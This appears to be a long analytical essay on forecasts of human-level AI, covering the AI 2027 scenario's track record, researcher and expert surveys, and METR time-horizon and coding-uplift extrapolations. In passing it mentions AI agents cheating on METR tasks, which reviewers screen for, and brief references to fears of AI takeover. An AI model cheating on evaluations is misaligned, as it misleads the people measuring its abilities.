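Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At a pace of 75%, progress that took nine months in the scenario takes twelve in reality. They first put the pace at about 65%. In August 2026, with more data, the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. The project's largest numerical error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. The scenario also had China merging its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which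 didn't happen.

This is a good result for a detailed forecast made 16 months earlier, but the forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends heavily on the measure used. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success in real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied.

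By contrast, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this would put the AI speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

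The group's own dates have moved a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In spring 2026 its forecasters moved their dates earlier, and in November they moved them much earlier. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers went from about 2030 to 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but anyone who had planned around one of these dates would have had to change plans within months.

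### A year's progress in three weeks

Recent forecasts by LEAP's panel were too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the AI completes four times out of five. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

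On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 84% of the increase the experts expected by December. Anthropic must have built the model before METR could report on it, so some of the progress had probably already happened when the experts answered. But their median implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, and it had already doubled with more than seven months of the year left.

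The final figure for 2026 may be hard to establish, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Marcus objected in May that METR's better-known figure for the same model, about 16 hours, is based on only 50% success and covers only software. LEAP's question used the stricter 80% standard, but his point about software still applies, so an accurate forecast of time horizons doesn't necessarily tell us when a machine could do other work, such as running a restaurant.

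### What the record justifies

The record of past predictions justifies wide ranges, as long as they allow for early arrival as well as late. People who have just read about Simon and Minsky tend to extend only the late end. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a range 85 years wide, but they put only a 5% chance on the system they were asked about arriving before 2035.

Past predictions also give reason to distrust single dates, even from forecasters with good records. Vinge's headline date has passed, but his range extends beyond it and could still prove right. *AI 2027* was named for a year earlier than its writers' median forecasts at the time of publication. The most useful forecasts include a range, a precise definition and earlier milestones that anyone can check.

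There is less reason to correct every forecast in the same direction. Expert panels have recently underestimated progress on tests with clear answers, so it is reasonable to move their forecasts for such tests earlier. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have mostly needed to be moved later. If progress continues at 70 to 90% of the pace in a scenario, each remaining year of that scenario will take between 13 and 17 months.

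Neither correction is easy to apply to predictions of human-level machine intelligence. Inferring from an olympiad medal that a machine will soon do every job would repeat Simon's mistake, because the medal doesn't test most of what those jobs require. Forecasters also learn from their errors, so adjusting their latest dates for an old bias may correct it twice. For measurable abilities, a better starting point is the simple trend that individual forecasters failed to beat in 2022, with a wide margin of uncertainty on both sides.

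## What do researchers and forecasters expect now?

Several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI before 2030, forecasters on the website Metaculus expect it in the early 2030s, and the latest large survey of AI researchers points to 2042. All three groups have moved their dates earlier in recent years. They still disagree by decades, partly because they answered different questions. Nearly all of them answered before the AI results of autumn 2026.

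### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. For the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the researchers interviewed machine-learning specialists to develop the questions. They asked respondents about human-level AI in several ways. The later surveys repeated most of the questions, so we can compare the results.

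The fourth survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
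| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | After 2120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over the next year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

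Respondents disagreed a lot about the date, which the average doesn't show. The 2023 answers put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2027 at 10%, while some respondents thought it was centuries away. Those who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Yet when asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% of respondents said "a lot".

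Most of the people AI Impacts invited to its surveys didn't reply. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 the response rate was 15%. Commenters on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 results, disagreed about how much the low response rate matters, and one thought it didn't seriously undermine the main conclusions. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates that year, which is reassuring, but people who care about the future of AI may still have been more likely to reply.

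The choice of whom to invite is a clearer problem. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably includes too few staff from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these conferences. Those staff have seen the newest models. If they expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, the survey's date is later than it would be if they were fairly represented.

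### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 dates for HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation) are 69 years apart, although jobs are made up of tasks.

In the survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks, and a different random group of 774 answered the one about occupations. The gap therefore doesn't mean that researchers contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should have similar views, so the gap must come mostly from the questions.

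The questions differed in more than one word. Respondents asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by science and healthcare.

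Grace and colleagues don't know which difference matters most. Fear of disruption can't easily explain the whole gap, because respondents would have to expect disruption to delay science by about seventy years. More plausibly, picturing a surgeon at work made people think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" didn't bring to mind. Some may also have assumed that machines would have to replace workers in practice, even though they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

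If so, most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. Other answers support this. The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and their combined answers reached 50% only after 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight.

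Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, three years longer than they expected HLMI to take, even though HLMI includes the work of mathematicians. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the survey's average forecast gave even odds that machines could do everything by 2047. Comparing a median with an average exaggerates the conflict, but these answers are still hard to reconcile.

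The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in the latest survey. The occupations date moved 66 years earlier in that time, so it is weak evidence that people will still have jobs at the end of the century.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises against quoting a single median year. His range summarizes what these researchers believed better than either 2047 or 2116, though averaging the two sets of answers doesn't help if one of the questions was misleading.

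### What the LEAP panel expects

The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 covered AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date for AGI was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

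Neither date is therefore the year by which the panel gives AGI an even chance. The overall chance by a given year is:

chance by that year = 80% × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance on the right reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between, so a straight line puts their overall date at about 2057. The superforecasters' median is three years earlier, so if their dates are spread like the experts', their overall date is about 2054.

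This calculation is approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. Suppose one forecaster gives 95% and 2050, another gives 80% and 2070, and a third gives 45% and 2040. The medians are still 80% and 2050, so the calculation again gives about 2057. But the first forecaster's overall chance reaches 50% soon after 2050, the second's reaches it after 2070, and the third's never does, so the median date is after 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid this error by calculating that date for each person and then taking the median.

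Even the 2057 date may make the panel sound more cautious than it is. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039. A few very high estimates could explain part of the difference, since the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. But the difference also suggests that some experts think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI, which covers every office profession.

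Panellists also seem to think programming is much easier to automate than other work. The median superforecaster expects that by 2028, AI will succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a person eight hours. That is 19 years before the superforecasters' median date for AGI.

### A disputed question about 2030

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what share of the panel would eventually say each one best described what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes, but the survey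 had no lower option for someone who expected AI to stagnate.

The post argues that this could cause anchoring, where a figure or example in a question pulls people's answers towards it. For example, people may guess a higher price for a bottle of wine if they have just seen a very expensive one. One of the report's authors replied that anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened.

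The reply shows that people could answer the question, but the scenarios may still have influenced their answers. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to give different scenarios to different random groups, as AI Impacts did with tasks and occupations. The post mentions a survey in which wording had an even larger effect. People's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike.

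The slow scenario now looks too cautious about mathematics. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems before the end of 2030, but AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis four years before that. The scenario may still be too optimistic about household robots, which Metaculus forecasters didn't expect to reach the level it describes until mid-2032. The AGI question from 2026 has no scenarios, so these criticisms don't affect the 2050 date.

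### Whether current methods are enough

Sceptics often quote a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers conducted by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of those surveyed, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

This is a strong majority, but the question was about methods rather than dates. A researcher could think AGI needs a new idea and still expect someone to find it next year. Hassabis, for example, thinks AGI will probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, but expects it within three years.

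A smaller poll shows that this combination is fairly common. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The poll defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it hadn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it was impossible. Yet 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

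Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. People who think AGI needs a breakthrough therefore don't necessarily expect it to be far off. The poll is too small to show what AI researchers in general believe, and the people who chose to answer may be unusual.

It is also unclear what counted as a current approach in 2025. Since then, developers have trained models to reason for longer and given agents better ways to keep notes. Someone who answered "unlikely" could call these the new ideas AI needed, while someone who disagreed could call them extensions of existing approaches.

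### Metaculus, company heads and sceptics

Metaculus combines forecasts from the public, and nearly 2,000 people have answered its main question about AGI. In 2020 their median date was about 50 years away. By February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, 80,000 Hours reports. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

The question defines AGI by four conditions. One requires general robotic skill, so a system that could do every office job might not qualify. But none requires a system to work on its own for weeks or come up with new scientific ideas, so a system that met all four might still be unable to do most office jobs.

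Heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested about 2030, possibly sooner. By October, according to Tom's Guide, he was saying two to three years, or 2028 or 2029.

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AGI was likely within a few years and possible by 2027. He also predicted that AI would do most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In February, TechBullion reports, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expected AI to match people at most professional work in a year to a year and a half. Elon Musk had predicted AGI by 2025, and when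 it didn't arrive he changed the date to the end of 2026.

Some sceptics now give earlier dates than the average researcher in these surveys. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that today's agents are nowhere near general ability, but he puts AGI only about ten years away, earlier than the 2042 estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey. Chollet argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years, though we can't infer from this when he expected it to arrive.

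Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026 he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that AGI could arrive early if AI speeds up its own development, or late if developers run short of computing power around 2028 or notes turn out to be a poor substitute for lasting memory. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

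### Why the dates differ

| Who | When | Event | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
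| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 (gave no probability) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could replace AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, even if one office profession lasts until the 2050s, as LEAP's experts predict. People who disagree about the date of "AGI" may mean different things by the term.

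But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Thirty-three superforecasters who used the same definition as Metaculus in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, also used that definition and gave about a 28% chance by 2030, almost twenty years sooner.

Unlike the superforecasters, the Samotsvety team had seen ChatGPT. They also knew more about AI, but people who choose to study AI closely are more likely to have already thought it was important. We can't tell from these two forecasts how much of the difference came from better information and how much from who was answering. Metaculus has a similar problem, because people who like thinking about AI are more likely to answer questions about it.

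Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. More information may therefore not lead forecasters to agree. They have to judge whether AI's success at mathematics and programming will extend to other work, and no current measurement settles that.

Company heads know more than almost anyone about unreleased models, but they also need investors to believe that AI will soon be very valuable. They can have other motives too. Hassabis said he had used some of his urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That is a reason not to treat his dates as neutral estimates, though it doesn't mean he was making them up.

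Company leaders' forecasts also deserve some weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, while experts, superforecasters and the public were too pessimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Allowing Hassabis's two to three years to take one to three times as long gives a range from 2028 to 2035. But a rule that worked for short-term forecasts about products may not work for AGI.

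People who expect AI to advance very quickly also influence one another. Mother Jones describes those who worry most about AI taking over as "a small world". They read the same reports, so if ten of them agree on a date, that is weaker evidence than if ten people had reached it independently. Even among them, most think extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Forecasts made before autumn 2026

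Forecasts can go out of date within months. In January 2026 Kokotajlo pushed his median date for AGI back to 2034. By August he gave AI an even chance of being able to replace a company's AI researchers before 2029, but in October Voss reported only the January change. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now thought AI would probably become able to replace those researchers in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down.

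The age of the large surveys is a bigger problem. Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey before AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, and the AAAI survey is almost as old. The Metaculus, LEAP and Alexander forecasts date from the first half of 2026. The Cybernews poll ended before OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis later in October. Even the AI Futures Project's November forecasts came ten days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

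Those results should change some forecasts more than others. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis about 24 years earlier than researchers had expected in 2023 for a problem of that kind. Forecasters who gave a late date because they thought AI couldn't produce new ideas have good reason to move it earlier, but those who gave one because robots can't cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen have much less reason to do so.

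## What follows if measured progress continues?

If measured trends continue, AI agents will succeed at about half of month-long software tasks sometime between spring 2027 and spring 2028. A calculation based on how much AI speeds up programmers gives a similar date for an AI that a leading company would value more than all its programmers. Neither would be human-level machine intelligence. AI also seems to do much worse in everyday work than on the tests behind the best-known trend.

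### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, because nobody was sure what ordinary test scores meant in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

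1. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. METR connects the AI to suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
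3. A program fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is a logistic one, fitted to the logarithm of the human time. We can write it as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The larger b is, the faster that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported time horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, which makes b about 0.85.

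A 16-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance on a particular 16-hour task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

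The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which every fix reveals a new fault.

### From two seconds to a working week

The figures for GPT-3.5 through Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

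| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months in that update.

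Earlier estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting year. METR found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects these estimates. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The models hadn't changed, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates that spring, it cited its switch to the expanded set as one reason.

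The acceleration might also be temporary. A blog post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Companies can easily increase a small budget item tenfold, but they can't keep doing so once it is large. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

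### Extending the trend to a month

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 167 is:

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

That takes about 14 months from the release of Mythos Preview if the doubling time is four months, and about 24 months if it is seven. These estimates change if we start from either end of METR's 95% interval for the model (8.5 to 55 hours) or require 80% success.

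| Starting point | Doublings to a month | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 8.5 hours, 50% success | 4.3 | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 55 hours, 50% success | 1.6 | October 2026 | March 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 5.8 | March 2028 | August 2029 |

One of these dates has already passed. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, it needs to double twice more, which would take until about the end of April 2027 at the newest rate.

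The calculation assumes the growth stays exponential. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a curve that shoots up to infinity, and the exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than either. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. But the first half of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a good fit so far can't rule out a later slowdown.

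### Why a month of software work is not human-level ability

METR's tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends elsewhere, including in self-driving and in using ordinary computer programs. It found that time horizons were growing exponentially in other fields too, but from different levels. METR expects time horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

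Suppose a model has a one-month time horizon in software and a horizon a thousand times shorter in some other job. In that job, it would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten minutes. A thousandfold gap is ten doublings, so the second job would lag the first by more than three years at the faster rate and almost six at the slower. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it would not arrive until they could do the tasks in the slowest field.

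The human times also come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to newly hired employees or freelancers. Someone who has maintained the same program for years might finish a newcomer's month of work in a few days, because she already knows where everything is and why an earlier fix failed. An AI with a month-long time horizon would therefore have only a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a newcomer a month.

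Most jobs also involve other people, but none of METR's original tasks involves working with another person or AI.

### Few long tasks and a 50% standard

METR can't find the limit of a model's ability unless some of its tasks are too hard for the model. Of the 228 tasks in the expanded set, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, which is why the result for Mythos Preview is only a minimum.

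The intervals are therefore wide. Claude Opus 4.6's runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR has responded by adding harder tasks. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the original set and 2.3 times with the expanded one.

Noise matters less for the long-run trend than for comparing two models. If METR overestimates a time horizon by a factor of two, the dates in the table are too early by one doubling time, or four to seven months. Growth from two seconds to 16 hours takes almost 15 doublings, so errors of this size can't explain it.

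Gary Marcus's objection to the 50% standard is harder to answer. Few employers would want a worker who fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring the time horizon at 99% would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the fitted curve for Mythos Preview held at 99% reliability, the model's time horizon would be about four minutes. That matters less when the work is easy to check. A 50% chance of getting two days of programming done is valuable if a test shows in ten minutes whether the program works, but a 50% chance of a correct bridge design is of little use if another engineer has to redo all the calculations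 to check it.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He points to limitations that METR's researchers had listed themselves. A computer scores every task, so each must have a definite right answer. Few tasks require the AI to conserve a limited resource such as money, and few punish a single mistake severely. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

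METR accepts much of this. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when the researchers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to maintain it.

Witkin's criticisms are good reasons not to read a 16-hour time horizon as two days of an employee's work. But I think "almost nothing" goes too far, because on the same kinds of tasks, GPT-4 started failing at those that take people minutes, while later models succeeded at ones that take hours. Tidy tasks could explain why the figures are high, but not why they keep rising, unless AI is improving much faster at tidy work than at everything else.

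That may be happening, because companies can train models more easily on tasks that a program can check. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said these results didn't surprise him.

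### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

To know whether the trend holds in messier work, we need success rates from real jobs over several months. Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the trend doesn't hold there. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

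The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two ranges of task length. Fitting METR's type of curve to these rates provides a rough check on Naam's figure for OpenAI. The last two rows of the table show the result, which assumes that every task's length is the geometric mean of the endpoints of its range.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
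|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by luck. He raised his figure to allow for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the rough version extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

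The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is within the range METR has found, but the time horizon at 80% success hardly grew. Naam uses the 80% standard to claim that progress is far slower than forecast, and OpenAI's figures support him on that standard. OpenAI's agents are getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

Naam's figures also exaggerate how much METR's tests overstate the AI's ability. OpenAI's tasks are ones its own researchers would do, and they know the company's code. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR hires. A tenfold difference would shrink his 33-fold gap to about threefold and his 41-fold gap to about fourfold. The remaining gap is roughly two doublings, which would take eight months to just over a year.

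It is unclear how much the task mix affects OpenAI's results. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they delegated harder work, the success rates understate the improvement, but if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the rates overstate it. Success rates differed greatly between tasks, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

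A task counted as a success may still have needed human help. In earlier data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons rely on one organisation's tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gains more from a good result on a hard test than on an easy one. It can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

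In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best models at 161 points and the growth rate at about 15 points a year. Growth had been about eight points a year before 2024. iXBT reports similar recent rates of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate and 16.4 in OpenAI's internal version of the index.

Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double every four months. This agrees with METR's results but doesn't independently confirm them, because the rule came from models that METR had tested.

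An index of tests has the same weakness as the tests in it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest ECI scores of any model. The best agent also still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The index's points have no natural meaning. A score of 161 doesn't show how far a model is from human ability, and no particular score marks the arrival of AGI. To predict a date for AGI from the index, a forecaster has to connect it with something else.

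### Forecasting from coding uplift

Time horizons have a similar problem. The AI Futures Project originally used them to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. But nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need. It might be a month or ten years, and the forecasters weren't sure that any finite length would be enough.

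In August 2026 the group introduced a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this contribution grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for its three inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder.

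With these values, uplift goes from 2 to 3, 5, 9, 17 and then 33, so it passes 20 soon after the fourth doubling. The exact time is:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

= 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
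| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The uplift needed is the hardest input to know, but it has a fairly small effect on the wait. Raising it from 20 to 100 adds only a year. The doubling time matters much more, because the wait is proportional to it.

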